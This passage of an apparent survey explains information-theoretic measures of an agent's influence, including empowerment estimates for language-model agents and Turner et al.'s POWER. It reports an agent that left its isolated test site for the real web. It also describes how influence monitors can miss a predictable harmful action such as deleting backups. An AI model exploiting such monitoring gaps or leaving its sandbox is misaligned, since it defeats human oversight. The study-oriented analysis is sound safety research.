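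James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016) use this case in *Information Flows?* to show that transfer entropy can underestimate influence. One remedy, *causation entropy*, also takes the third process's past as known. It gives 1 bit from the switch to the lamp and another 1 bit from the wiring to the lamp, although the lamp has only 1 bit of uncertainty to explain.

James and colleagues also give an example in which they think transfer entropy is too high. A button switches a lamp on or off each time someone presses it, and a coin flip decides at each step whether anyone does. Knowing only whether someone pressed the button gives no information about whether the lamp is now on, and neither does knowing only the lamp's previous state. Transfer entropy from button to lamp is nevertheless 1 bit. They object that the button and the previous state provide this bit jointly, so it should not be described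 as having flowed from the button.

They explain both errors by dividing the information that two sources provide about a result into three parts. *Redundant* information is available from either source, *unique* information from only one of them, and *synergistic* information only from both together. Taking one source as known removes the redundant part but adds the synergistic part. Transfer entropy is therefore zero in the copying example, where all the information is redundant, and 1 bit in the push-button example, where it is all synergistic. They suggest that unique information would be a better measure of flow, but researchers had no generally accepted way to calculate it at the time.

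This criticism also applies to directed information, which the previous section used to define closed-loop empowerment. James and colleagues describe it as essentially a sum of transfer entropies. In the copying example, it is zero after the first step. Closed-loop empowerment largely avoids the problem because it is a maximum over policies. An agent in X's position that could choose its values freely, instead of copying, would have 1 bit of directed information to Y per step.

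### Causal information flow

Ay and Polani's own measure, *causal information flow*, replaces observed frequencies with interventions. They compare it to putting dye in a river. A hydrologist who wants to know where the water goes adds something that the river does not normally contain, then looks for it downstream. Here the "dye" is a random setting of X, unrelated to anything else in the system. In the simplest version, the formula is:

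I(X→Y) = Σ p(x) Σ p(y | do(x)) log₂ [p(y | do(x)) / Σₓ′ p(x′) p(y | do(x′))]

This measure is the mutual information between X and Y in an experiment that sets X at random, giving each value its usual frequency. The full definition also allows the experimenter to *impose* other variables S, which means holding them at fixed values while X varies. The result is then an average over the values of S.

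The information flow from the barometer reading to the storm is zero, because p(storm | do(reading)) is 1/2 whatever the reading is set to. The flow from pressure to the storm is 1 bit.

When Y's present value is imposed, the flow from X's present value to Y's next value is 1 bit for the two processes that copy each other and zero for the two that invert their own values. Ay and Polani impose Y's whole past instead, and their formula then gives 1 bit for the copying processes only at the first step. After that, X's present value is a copy of an imposed value, so it cannot vary.

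For the xor lamp, the flow from switch to lamp depends on whether the experimenter fixes the wiring. If they leave it alone, the lamp is on half the time whichever way they set the switch, so the flow is zero. If they hold the wiring at a known value, the switch determines the lamp, so the flow is 1 bit.

These two values apply to the two actors from the previous section, with no control over the lamp for the one who cannot see the wiring and 1 bit for the one who can. James and colleagues' objection to the push-button example therefore seems weaker, because someone who watches the lamp while pressing the button does have 1 bit of control, and a blindfolded person who loses track of the lamp has none. They conjecture that Ay and Polani's measure also fails to separate individual from joint influence, but its user must at least state which variables are imposed, and so which ones the actor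 is assumed to know.

Even complete control may not show up in records of the switch and lamp alone. Suppose a person who can see the wiring flips a coin each day to decide whether the lamp should be on, then sets the switch to get that result. The switch is up half the time when the lamp is on and half the time when it is off, because the position that turns the lamp on depends on the wiring. The mutual information between switch and lamp is therefore zero, although the person gets the result they chose every time. An evaluator would also have to record the wiring to find the connection.

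Information flow also depends on what would happen in situations that never occur. Imagine that an AI system and a human operator both receive the same instruction to open or close a valve, and both pass it on. They have never disagreed, so the records look the same under each of these three mechanisms:

| What the valve does if the two commands differ | Flow from the AI system to the valve, with the operator's command imposed |
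|---|---|
| It follows the AI system | 1 bit |
| It opens or closes at random | 0.31 bits |
| It follows the operator | 0 bits |

The first two rows correspond to an abstract example from Ay and Polani. To get 0.31, suppose that the operator's command is fixed at "open" and the AI system's command is "open" half the time. The valve then opens three times in four, which has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Knowing the AI system's command leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average, and the difference is 0.31. Safety depends on who would prevail in a disagreement, which years of smooth cooperation may not show.

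### The strength of a causal arrow

Janzing and colleagues ask how much a single arrow in a causal graph matters. They propose five postulates for a measure of its strength:

1. If a set of arrows has zero strength, the graph without them must still be compatible with the independences in the data.
2. If X is the only cause of Y and nothing else connects them, the strength of the arrow is their mutual information.
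3. The strength of the arrow from X to Y depends only on Y's mechanism and on how often each combination of Y's direct causes occurs.
4. The strength is at least the mutual information between X and Y given Y's other direct causes.
5. If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every part of the set.

To compute their measure, they cut the arrow and give the variable it pointed to random values of X, drawn with the same frequencies as before but independent of everything else. For example, suppose a vaccine works less well for older people, who are more likely to seek it. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection then means giving out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age or wishes.

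The strength of the arrow is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the new distribution to the old one, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If Y's only other direct cause is Z, this is:

C(X→Y) = Σ p(x,y,z) log₂ [p(y | x,z) / Σₓ′ p(x′) p(y | x′,z)]

In the xor lamp, the numerator is always 1, because the switch and wiring determine the lamp. The denominator is always 1/2, because a random switch setting makes the lamp equally likely to be on or off. The strength is therefore 1 bit, whether or not anyone can see the wiring.

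Janzing and colleagues argue that information flow violates their postulates whether or not the other cause is imposed. If the wiring is not imposed, the flow from switch to lamp is zero, even though the lamp would behave differently without the switch. If the wiring is imposed, the flow depends on how the switch and the wiring are related. Suppose a robot tries to keep the lamp off by matching the switch to the wiring, but gets it wrong 10% of the time. With the wiring imposed, only the robot's mistakes still vary, so the flow is 0.47 bits. If the wiring instead copied the switch with the same error rate, every combination would be as frequent as before, but the flow would be 1 bit. The arrow's strength is 1 bit in both cases.

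A robot that never makes a mistake is an even clearer example. The lamp is always off, and the flow from switch to lamp is zero with or without the wiring imposed. The arrow's strength is still 1 bit, since the lamp would be on half the time if someone cut the connection and set the switch at random. The same is true of any system that keeps something steady, such as a perfect thermostat, which leaves no variation in the temperature for its actions to explain. An AI system could likewise prevent people from ever changing a setting, and measures that rely on its usual behaviour would miss this.

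Arrow strength can miss influence that travels through redundant arrows. Janzing and colleagues describe a sender that transmits one bit over several identical lines to a receiver that takes the majority value. With three lines, cutting any one changes nothing because the other two still agree, so each arrow has zero strength, although together they have a strength of 1 bit. An evaluator who tested three copies of an AI system one at a time could therefore conclude that none of them influenced the outcome.

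Causal strength can also exceed channel capacity. When one source sends the same random bit to n receivers, the arrows have a total strength of n bits, so strength increases with the number of things affected. The channel from the source to all the receivers has a capacity of only 1 bit, because capacity measures the choice among results and the source can produce only two.

### Uncertainty removed and contributions added

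*Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2024) defines the influence of X on Y as a reduction in uncertainty about Y. *Causal entropy* is the uncertainty about Y that remains after someone sets X, averaged over the values of X according to how often the analyst chooses to set each one. *Causal information gain* is the uncertainty about Y before anyone intervenes, minus the causal entropy.

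The gain can be negative because it is measured against the undisturbed world. The perfect robot leaves no uncertainty about the lamp, but setting the switch without regard to the wiring creates one bit of uncertainty, so the gain is −1 bit. The gain can also be positive when the actor has no choice. Suppose a lamp is on half the time and the only intervention is to pull out its fuse. The lamp will then certainly be off, so the gain is 1 bit, even though the mutual information between a constant action and its result is zero. This makes the gain a rather poor measure of how many options someone has, but it might help detect actions that permanently fix an outcome.

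The gain can even increase along a causal chain. In an example from Simoes and colleagues, setting the first variable yields a gain of half a bit for the second and a full bit for the third. The intervention leaves two values of the second variable possible, but both lead to the same value of the third.

None of these measures distinguishes influence that an entity adds from influence that it passes on. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with trains. Suppose train A is late, train B waits for A, and train C waits for B. B's *intrinsic contribution* is only the delay that B adds to the one caused by A.

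The calculation expresses every variable as a function of its direct causes and its own random noise, then substitutes these functions into one another until the final result depends only on the noise. A variable's contribution is the amount by which knowing its noise reduces uncertainty about the result, averaged over the possible orders of learning the noise terms. In the xor lamp, learning how the switch's coin landed removes no uncertainty about the lamp if we learn it first, and 1 bit if we already know the wiring. The switch and the wiring therefore contribute half a bit each.

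The same paper describes three authors who take turns writing one section each of a document. The last author could also have changed the other two sections. Similarly, the driver of a bank's money van could steal the cash and so has a large potential influence on the bank's revenue, but an ordinary account of that revenue would leave the driver out. Janzing and colleagues conclude that different notions of influence coexist for good reasons. An AI system that forwards people's messages unchanged contributes nothing intrinsically, but it may be able to rewrite every one of them. Someone looking for potential danger would want to know both what the system contributes and what it could change.

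### How these measures compare with empowerment

Potential empowerment is an interventional measure because it is based on what would follow if the action were chosen freely. If we replace the usual frequencies p(x) in the simplest formula for causal information flow with the ones that maximise the result, we get the capacity of the channel from X to Y. If the actor can see another variable, we find the maximum separately for each value of that variable.

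The last column below gives each measure's value for the robot that always keeps the lamp off.

| Measure | Does it intervene? | Input distribution | Possible or actual influence | Perfect robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer entropy | No | Observed | Neither; it measures prediction | 0 bits |
| Causal information flow | Yes | The entity's usual one | Actual | 0 bits |
| Arrow strength | Yes, by cutting the arrow | The usual one, made independent of other causes | Actual | 1 bit |
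| Causal information gain | Yes | Chosen by the analyst | Depends on that choice | −1 bit |
| Intrinsic contribution | Yes, but keeps the entity's usual reactions | The entity's own noise | Actual, without what it inherited | 0 bits |
| Potential empowerment | Yes | The one that maximises the result | Possible | 1 bit if it can see the wiring, otherwise 0 |

In their 2013 paper, Janzing and colleagues describe mutual information as measuring factual influence and capacity as measuring potential influence. They prefer mutual information because capacity may depend on inputs that rarely or never occur, whose effects are hard to estimate from sparse data. This is reasonable for scientists who want to explain a system's normal behaviour, but mutual information would miss most of the control that the agent in the previous section had through one unusual action out of 100.

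### What each measure needs in practice

Transfer entropy is popular largely because it can be calculated from logs alone, but the result may depend on how the analyst prepares the data. In *The problem of infinite information flow*, Bian and Bollt (2025) prove that when continuous variables determine one another without noise, transfer entropy is generally either zero or infinite. Finite values reported in such cases come from limited data or from rounding. Bian and Bollt suggest deliberately rounding to a grid of fixed size so that the values can at least be compared. Their formula for the resulting transfer entropy is a conjecture supported by numerical examples.

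Logs can sometimes give a good approximation to causal information flow. Lizier and Prokopenko (2018), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, tested this on a *cellular automaton*, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and that update based on their own state and those of their two neighbours. Much of the row settled into a repeating pattern, where a cell's own long history predicted its next state well even though its neighbours were helping to cause it. As a result, transfer entropy from a cell to its right-hand neighbour was only 0.080 bits with a 16-step history, while the information flow was 0.523 bits. Taking the receiving cell's other neighbour into account raised transfer entropy to 0.193 bits. Also shortening the history to the single step that affects the next state raised it to 0.521 bits, almost equal to the flow.

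That approximation requires knowing which variables are direct causes and having records that cover the important combinations of their values. Lizier and Prokopenko give the example of a short circuit that starts a fire only when flammable material is nearby. Transfer entropy cannot reveal this connection unless the records include a short circuit near flammable material with no other source of fire.

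With a causal graph, logs can sometimes provide the interventional probabilities themselves. The *back-door adjustment* uses a set of variables U that X does not affect and that blocks every non-causal route between X and Y:

p(y | do(x)) = Σ p(y | x,u) p(u)

For the barometer, U is the air pressure. Suppose the barometer is wrong on 10% of days, so the records include some low readings at high pressure. After a low reading, a storm always followed if the pressure was low and never if it was high. Each pressure occurs half the time, so p(storm | do(reading = low)) is 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2, which is correct. The method fails with a perfect barometer, because a low reading never occurs at high pressure and the records contain no cases from which to estimate the probability of a storm under that combination. The valve that always received matching commands has the same problem.

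Measuring arrow strength also requires a causal graph and the assumption that no hidden variable influences more than one of the recorded ones. Given an estimate of Y's mechanism, an analyst can simulate the cut by shuffling the recorded values of X and recalculating Y, then compare the result with the original data. Janzing and colleagues tried this on simulated linear systems. Their estimates generally followed the true values, but some were noticeably biased, and the errors were large when two processes determined each other with almost no noise.

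Intrinsic contribution depends on the exact function that produces each variable, not just on the graph and the probabilities. Suppose Y is a fair coin flip unrelated to X in the data. X contributes nothing if Y is pure noise, but half a bit if Y is X xor a hidden random key, as in an encrypted message. Simoes and colleagues leave practical methods for estimating causal information gain to future work.

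Calculating potential empowerment requires knowing the effect of every available action, including those the entity has never taken. Only a trustworthy model or an experiment can provide this information. Experiments are often easier with software than with people or economies, since an evaluator may be able to restore a simulated environment to an earlier state, substitute a different action and run it again. For the valve in the earlier example, one such test would be enough, with the AI system sending "open" and the operator sending "close". Repeating the test a few times would also show whether the valve responds at random.

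## Effective empowerment: influence as exercised by language-model agents

*The Geometry of Empowerment* distinguishes being in control from actively exerting control, using the example of a hiker at the top of a mountain who can stay there, with every trail still open, or take one of the trails down. Suppose four trails lead to four different villages, and the climb back up is too long to attempt the same day. At the peak, the hiker can end the day in any of five places, so their potential empowerment, the most influence their position allows, is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, and it falls to zero once they reach a village.

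*Effective empowerment* is the mutual information between actions and later states under a given policy. A hiker at the peak who picks one of the five options at random has an effective empowerment of 2.32 bits, but usually gives up the other options. If the hiker always stays at the peak, every option remains open, but effective empowerment is zero. The paper credits this distinction to Capdepuy, who called it "actualized" empowerment.

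Researchers can try to estimate effective empowerment from records of behaviour because, unlike potential empowerment, it doesn't depend on what untried actions would do. This makes it attractive for studying *language-model agents*. In these systems, a language model reads a description of its situation, writes its next action as text, such as an instruction to click a link, and then reads the result.

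### A predictable agent scores zero

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) gives a simple upper limit on effective empowerment. In a given state s, with A as the action and S* as the later state:

I(A; S* | s) ≤ H(A | s)

An agent's actions can't provide more information about the future than there is uncertainty about which actions it will take. A policy that always takes the same action in a given state therefore scores zero there, like the robot that always went north. Suppose an AI agent deletes a company's backups every time it logs in. By this measure, it has no more influence in that state than an agent that logs in and does nothing.

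The score also falls gradually as an agent becomes more predictable. Suppose that an agent is on an administration page with four buttons, each of which has its own certain result:

| Probabilities of the four buttons | Effective empowerment | Potential empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 1.36 bits | 2 bits |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.24 bits | 2 bits |
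| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0 bits | 2 bits |

Scoring each action separately doesn't solve the problem. In this example, an action of probability p scores log₂(1/p) bits. In the third row, the usual button scores 0.04 bits and each of the others scores 6.64. If the usual button deletes the backups and the others change the colour of the page, a monitor that flagged high scores would flag the colour changes and miss the deletion.

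*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* makes good use of this property. Its assistant suggests text that the human would almost certainly have written anyway, because typing it gives the human little influence, and leaves the less predictable choices to the human. But someone worried about a dangerous AI system still has reason to care about harmful actions that are predictable.

An agent's effective empowerment can therefore be positive only if its actions vary between occasions that look the same. They may vary because the model samples its words partly at random, because the agent has different goals on different occasions, or because it has information that the recorded state leaves out. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that if an agent pursues each goal deterministically, its actions generate no directed information once we know its goal. They add that rational pursuit tends to be deterministic,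 which makes pursuing a goal and maximising directed information opposite activities.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* uses a slightly different definition, in which the agent draws a skill at random and effective empowerment is the mutual information between the skill and a later state. An agent can behave predictably for each skill and still have a high score, as long as different skills lead to different results. For a language-model agent, we could treat the user's instruction as the skill. The score would then measure how much the instruction determines the outcome. This is close to goal revelation, which the next section covers.

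### Estimating effective empowerment from text

A project at MATS, a research training programme in AI safety, made it possible to measure the effective empowerment of language-model agents. The early project page, *Scaling Empowerment Estimation of a Language Model Agent*, presents estimating empowerment as a way to measure whether such agents seek power. For example, an agent that gained administrator rights should show higher empowerment even if nobody had listed this as a warning sign. The resulting paper, *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026), concentrates more on measuring general capability.

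Song and colleagues define the effective empowerment of a policy π as:

E(π) = average of log₂ [P(s* | s, a) / P(s* | s)]

The later state s* is a random number of steps ahead of state s, with nearer steps more likely. The numerator is the probability of s* after the agent takes action a in s. The denominator is the probability of s* after s, averaged over the actions the agent takes there. The outer average is over the states, actions and later states that occur under the policy.

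For instance, suppose an agent using an email inbox opens one of four messages, each equally often. After the action "open message 1", the text of message 1 appears with certainty. Without knowing the action, we would give that text a probability of 1/4. The ratio of the two probabilities is 4, which contributes 2 bits.

Counting how often each text follows each other text works only in small worlds. A web page can appear in countless slightly different versions, and most of them occur just once. Song and colleagues therefore use *contrastive estimation*, which trains a neural network to tell real continuations from false ones:

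1. Record many runs, each of which is a series of observations and actions in text.
2. Pick an observation, the action that the agent took next, and a later observation from the same run.
3. Convert each text to a list of 32 numbers, with an existing text encoder and a small trainable addition, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
4. Compute two scores for how well the later observation fits the earlier one. One score takes the action into account and the other doesn't.
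5. Compare the real continuation with later observations from other runs, in batches of 256, and adjust the network so that the real one scores higher than the rest.
6. After training, subtract the score without the action from the score with it, and average the result over the recorded runs.

In the inbox example, suppose message 1 makes up 1% of all later observations in the data. Knowing the agent was in the inbox raises the probability of message 1 to 25%, so an ideal score without the action is log₂ 25 ≈ 4.64. Knowing the action as well raises it to 100%, so an ideal score with the action is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64. The difference is 2 bits, as before. The 1% cancels out, so the researchers never had to count how often each message appears.

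### Bias in the estimate

Each score can be off by an unknown amount, which can differ between observations and between actions. Step 5 compares candidates for the same starting point, so it can show that one fits better than another but not that all the scores are too high. The subtraction in step 6 removes this error only if both scores are off by the same amount, which Song and colleagues acknowledge is not guaranteed. They state that the error disappears for a perfectly trained network as the number of candidates in each comparison grows without limit.

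There is some reason to doubt this, because adding 1 to every score for a given observation and action changes neither the ranking of the candidates nor the training objective, however many candidates there are. So nothing in the objective pushes the error towards zero. The structure of the network may still keep the error small, but it is important to check this against known values.

The estimates can be negative, even though true mutual information can't be. Each of the two training objectives gives a lower bound on a mutual information, but the difference between the two scores isn't a lower bound, so it can be too high as well as too low.

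### Checks in two games

Song and colleagues tested the method in text versions of two games. In the first, an agent moves around a 5-by-5 grid. In one version immovable boxes surround the agent, in another they leave a way out, and in a third the agent can push the boxes that surround it. The second game is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the agent moves four disks between three rods and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. These rules allow 81 arrangements. The agent had a random target in each run. GPT-4o-mini played the grid game and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the Tower of Hanoi, for a total of 800 runs.

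These games have few enough states for direct counting. The contrastive estimates ranked the states in a similar order to the counts (rank correlation 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). As expected, scores were lowest when the agent was surrounded by boxes it couldn't move and highest when it could push the boxes. Moves allowed by the rules also scored higher than moves that had no effect.

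The "exact" values in this comparison come from frequencies in the agents' recorded runs. Agreement therefore shows that the network recovers a statistical relationship in those records, but not that the relationship is causal. Counts can also mislead when there is little data. If an agent visits a state twice, takes a different action each time and ends up in a different place each time, counting gives 1 bit even if the actions did not affect where it ended up.

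The researchers then had a small language model reword every observation. Direct counting did badly because it treats differently worded descriptions of the same position as different states. Its typical error was 0.302 bits in the grid and 0.438 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. The contrastive estimate's typical error was 0.048 and 0.127 bits, slightly lower than with the original wording.

However, an appendix gives a less favourable result for the Tower of Hanoi. Rewording the text lowered the average estimate from 0.223 to 0.025 bits, whereas counting the original states gave 0.295. The reworded average is therefore 0.27 bits too low, which is hard to reconcile with a typical error of 0.127. The appendix describes the method as only partly robust, and more robust in the grid than in the Tower of Hanoi. This matters because the main reason for using the method is that it should cope with varied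 text.

Asking a language model to estimate empowerment is a poor alternative. Song and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the definition of empowerment and statistics on each state, and its estimates were 10 to 25 times too high.

### Reasoning, memory and difficulty

By default, the agents wrote out their reasoning before each action, a technique called *chain of thought*. Without it, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a smaller grid with six movable boxes, and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. The rules hadn't changed, so the agents' potential empowerment in any given position was the same, but they used much less of it.

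Memory had a smaller effect. Showing the agent its last three responses, rather than none, raised the score in the Tower of Hanoi from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Larger versions of the Qwen2.5 model scored higher than smaller ones, but this pattern did not hold for Gemma 3 or Llama 3.2. Across these variations, agents with higher effective empowerment tended to collect more reward.

Song and colleagues also computed the maximum possible empowerment in each game, using the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. With more boxes on the grid or disks on the tower, the agents achieved a smaller share of that maximum and reached their targets less often. So a language-model agent may exercise far less influence than its position allows because it plays badly, and a low score today is weak evidence of what a better model would do with the same access.

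### Websites and customer service

The next tests used WebArena, a set of realistic but isolated websites where an agent completes tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. Song and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on four of the sites. They added goals written by a language model to get enough runs for the estimator, but excluded these goals when calculating rewards. Each cell below gives effective empowerment in bits, then average reward, which is lower when success takes more steps.

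| Site | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab (software projects) | 0.42; 0.032 | 0.51; 0.063 | 0.38; 0.035 |
| Reddit (forum) | 0.42; 0.015 | 0.71; 0.054 | 0.39; 0.032 |
| Shopping Admin (running a shop) | 0.36; 0.046 | 0.46; 0.069 | 0.36; 0.060 |
| Shopping (buying from it) | 0.50; 0.070 | 0.69; 0.066 | 0.55; 0.059 |

Song and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between empowerment and reward on the first three sites. Much of this agreement comes from GPT-4o, which is highest on both measures. On GitLab and Reddit, GPT-4o-mini has higher estimated empowerment than o3 but lower reward. On Reddit, o3 completed 17% of its tasks and GPT-4o-mini 5%. It is also unclear how Song and colleagues obtained these correlations from four models, because a rank correlation over four untied pairs can be 1, 0.8 or 0.6, for example, but not 0.83 or 0.94.

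On the Shopping site, there was no clear relationship. Song and colleagues suggest that the agents could already navigate the site well enough and were limited by their ability to reason about prices. Across all sixteen pairs of model and site, the correlation dropped to 0.39. The simpler measures they tried, such as how varied the agent's actions were or how many different pages it visited, had lower correlations, ranging from −0.38 to 0.16. But with sixteen independent pairs, a rank correlation would have to be about 0.5 to reach the usual 5% level of statistical significance.

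Qwen2.5 did poorly on the Reddit tasks but had about the same effective empowerment as GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 43 of its 106 runs, it left the test site, a copy of Reddit, for outside websites, most often the real Reddit. These visits raised its effective empowerment by adding to the variety of pages it reached. Song and colleagues call this behavior jailbreaking, although they also describe it as confusion between the copy and the real site.

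This is an error in the score as a measure of capability, but arguably a success for monitoring, since the agent was acting where nobody had meant it to go. The task results alone would have shown only that the agent failed. An evaluator would still have had to look at the runs to discover where it had gone, because ordinary browsing could have produced the same score.

The last benchmark was τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer requests by calling software tools. In its airline tasks, effective empowerment increased with model size, as expected. It was 0.59 bits for Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.71 with 7 billion and 0.74 with 32 billion, and the models' rewards were in the same order.

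In the retail tasks, the order was reversed. All three models passed only 3% to 7% of these tasks, and the smaller ones often called tools that didn't exist. Different invalid calls produced different error messages, so the agent's actions did influence what it saw next, but only by changing the error message. Across all six pairs of model and task type, the correlation with reward was 0.71, which Song and colleagues present as only descriptive. With six pairs, a correlation this high could easily arise by chance.

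### The login study

Song and colleagues also tested whether the method can detect when an agent gains access to something. WebArena normally logs the agent in automatically, but in a modified version of Shopping Admin, the agent had to find a username and password on another page and enter them before starting its task. The paper calls this page hidden, but the printed prompt template includes its address. Logging in was therefore a necessary part of the job and doesn't indicate that the agent was seeking power.

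GPT-4o succeeded in logging in during 137 of 182 runs when it could see its previous step. It failed in all 20 runs without that memory, and GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182 of its runs. The researchers then compared the scores for typing correct and incorrect login details, averaged within each of GPT-4o's runs:

| What the agent typed | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Username or password | 0.268 bits | −0.094 bits |
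| Password only | 0.154 bits | −0.112 bits |

Both differences were statistically significant. The difference for usernames alone, 0.204 bits, was not significant because there were only 22 incorrect entries. The estimator had no information that logging in was important, so these results are the most direct evidence that effective empowerment can reveal a gain in access without a list of warning signs.

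The result has two limitations. First, the true average can't be negative even for a particular kind of action, so the −0.094 must be an error. It accounts for about a quarter of the 0.362-bit gap between correct and incorrect entries. Second, the unknown amounts in the scores can differ between actions, so they could affect this kind of comparison.

Second, the login may stand out only because it sometimes failed. Suppose, as a simplification, that three runs in four get in and the rest stay outside for good. A correct password then makes every page inside 4/3 times as likely as before, which contributes log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.42 bits. If every run got in, the same password would contribute nothing. A more capable agent that always broke in would therefore look less influential at that moment than one that often failed.

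### Whether the estimate is causal

The following objection does not come from Song and colleagues. It follows from their formula and from the way they collected the runs.

Agents had different goals in different runs, and the goal affects every action in a run. An action can therefore predict a later state without helping to cause it. Suppose an agent's goal is to find a printer in half of its runs and a camera in the other half. In every run, it starts on the same page, writes the product's name in a notepad that it never reads again, and then opens the product's page. The note perfectly predicts which page the agent reaches, so the formula gives the writing of the note 1 bit of effective empowerment. But if an evaluator changed the note, the agent would still open the same page, so the interventional value is zero.

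The problem arises because the formula measures influence over several steps, and a hidden goal affects the actions in between as well as the first one. Over a single step, the goal can't create a false connection between the action and the next state if the records show the full state, because the next state then depends only on the present state and action. Directed information adds up influence one step at a time, so it avoids the problem in fully observed worlds.

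The theoretical argument in the paper has the same feature. Song and colleagues adapt an earlier proof that effective empowerment sets a lower limit on average reward, under strong assumptions about the goals and the agent. When the later state is far enough in the future, the proof treats it as depending on the reward the agent was pursuing and no longer on the present action itself. The action is then informative only as evidence about that reward, so all of the "influence" comes from the shared goal.

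The login study may contain a similar effect. When Song and colleagues averaged over individual actions, typing a correct username scored 0.448 bits and typing a correct password 0.210, although the password completes the login. One explanation is that typing the correct username is evidence that the agent has found the login details and will probably enter the right password next. Some of the username's score is causal, since the login would fail with a wrong one. But an agent that had never seen the password would not get in even if someone typed the correct username for it.

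Giving the estimator the goal would remove most of this false influence, but it would bring back the problem of predictable actions, because an agent's actions vary less once its goal is known. It is not entirely clear whether the estimator had the goal when it produced the published numbers. Song and colleagues write that the estimator never refers to goals, but they list the objective as part of each recorded web run, and their Tower of Hanoi prompt shows the target next to the current arrangement.

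Repeating runs with a changed action, as with the valve in the previous section, would settle the question, provided the agent kept its original goal. If the evaluator picks replacement actions at the agent's usual frequencies, this method measures causal influence but still gives zero for an agent that always does the same thing. To detect the influence of the agent that always deletes the backups, the evaluator would have to include actions that the agent never takes on its own.

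### Older models and newer methods

The models in these experiments are now old. The newest OpenAI model in the study, o3, came out in April 2025. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5 date from 2024, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was used in the games, dates from 2023. The three OpenAI models in the WebArena tests completed 5% to 17% of their tasks. The retail results show that the measure can fail for agents that almost never succeed. The problem of predictable actions suggests that it may also fail for agents that almost always succeed, but no agent in the study was good enough to test this.

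As of October 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the study on newer language-model agents. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later work, but it estimates potential rather than effective empowerment from records. The method learns 50 skills, uses the recorded transitions to predict where each would lead, and adjusts the skills to make their results as easy to tell apart as possible. The estimate is the mutual information between skill and later state. In principle, it can count behaviour that the recorded agent never carried out in full, as long as the records contain the parts.

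Garg and colleagues tested the estimate on simulated robots, not on text. In a maze, it was highest at junctions and low in dead ends. In a football game played by a four-legged robot, it was highest around the ball. They also adapted the method of Song and colleagues to these environments, and it produced a reasonable but noisy map that captured only the broad pattern. These results were judged by eye because exact values are too hard to compute in these environments.

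They also point out that the number of candidates limits how much information this kind of contrastive training can demonstrate. Picking the real continuation out of 8 candidates can demonstrate at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. With the batches of 256 in the language-model study, the limit is 8 bits, far above any value Song and colleagues report. The limit could matter for an agent with much more control over its surroundings.

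One of Garg and colleagues' tests shows the problem of predictable actions. In one set of football recordings, the robot almost always dribbled when it was near the ball. The test varied how closely the learned skills had to imitate the recorded behaviour. With loose imitation, estimated empowerment peaked at the ball. With strict imitation, every skill dribbled, so the skills were indistinguishable and estimated empowerment was low exactly where the robot had the most control.

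## Power averaged over many possible goals

Someone who can set a dial to a million positions, none of which matters to anybody, has high empowerment but little power in the ordinary sense. We usually call people powerful if they could get what they want, whatever that turned out to be. Money is a form of power because it helps with many different goals. Chains leave a prisoner with little power because they get in the way of most goals. Several researchers have turned this idea into measures that average over many possible goals.

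### POWER: the average of the best attainable reward

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) represents a goal as a reward function R, which gives each state a number. The agent collects the reward of every state it visits, and a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its full amount, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. The optimal value V*(s) is the largest discounted total the agent can expect to collect starting from state s.

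The average of V*(s) over many reward functions is almost a measure of power, but it includes the reward of the starting state, which the agent can't change, and it usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues therefore subtract the first reward and rescale the rest:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

This is the average reward per future step, weighted toward nearer steps, that an agent could get if it learned its goal in state s and then acted perfectly.

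For example, suppose that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn independently of the others. A robot that someone has switched off for good stays in one state, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of a single draw. A robot that can stay in its room or move next door and stay there will pick the room with the higher reward. Its POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. If it can visit the room next door but has to come back a step later, it can get the higher reward only every other step when that reward is next door. With γ = 0.9, its POWER is about 0.59.

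In general, if the agent can reach n states in one step and stay in any of them, its POWER is n/(n + 1):

| States where the agent can go and stay | POWER | One-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| 4 | 0.80 | 2 bits |
| 100 | 0.99 | 6.64 bits |

Each doubling of an agent's options adds one bit of empowerment but a smaller and smaller amount of POWER, because an agent with many options can already get close to the best reward for almost any goal. POWER also differs by at most 1 − γ between two states if the agent can move from either one to the other in one step with certainty and rewards lie between 0 and 1. So for a patient agent, with γ close to 1, only moves that it can't easily undo change its POWER much.

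### Why optimal policies tend to keep options open

POWER depends on the distribution of rewards. If the only possible goal is to be switched off, the switched-off state has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore look for comparisons that hold for most ways of assigning rewards to states.

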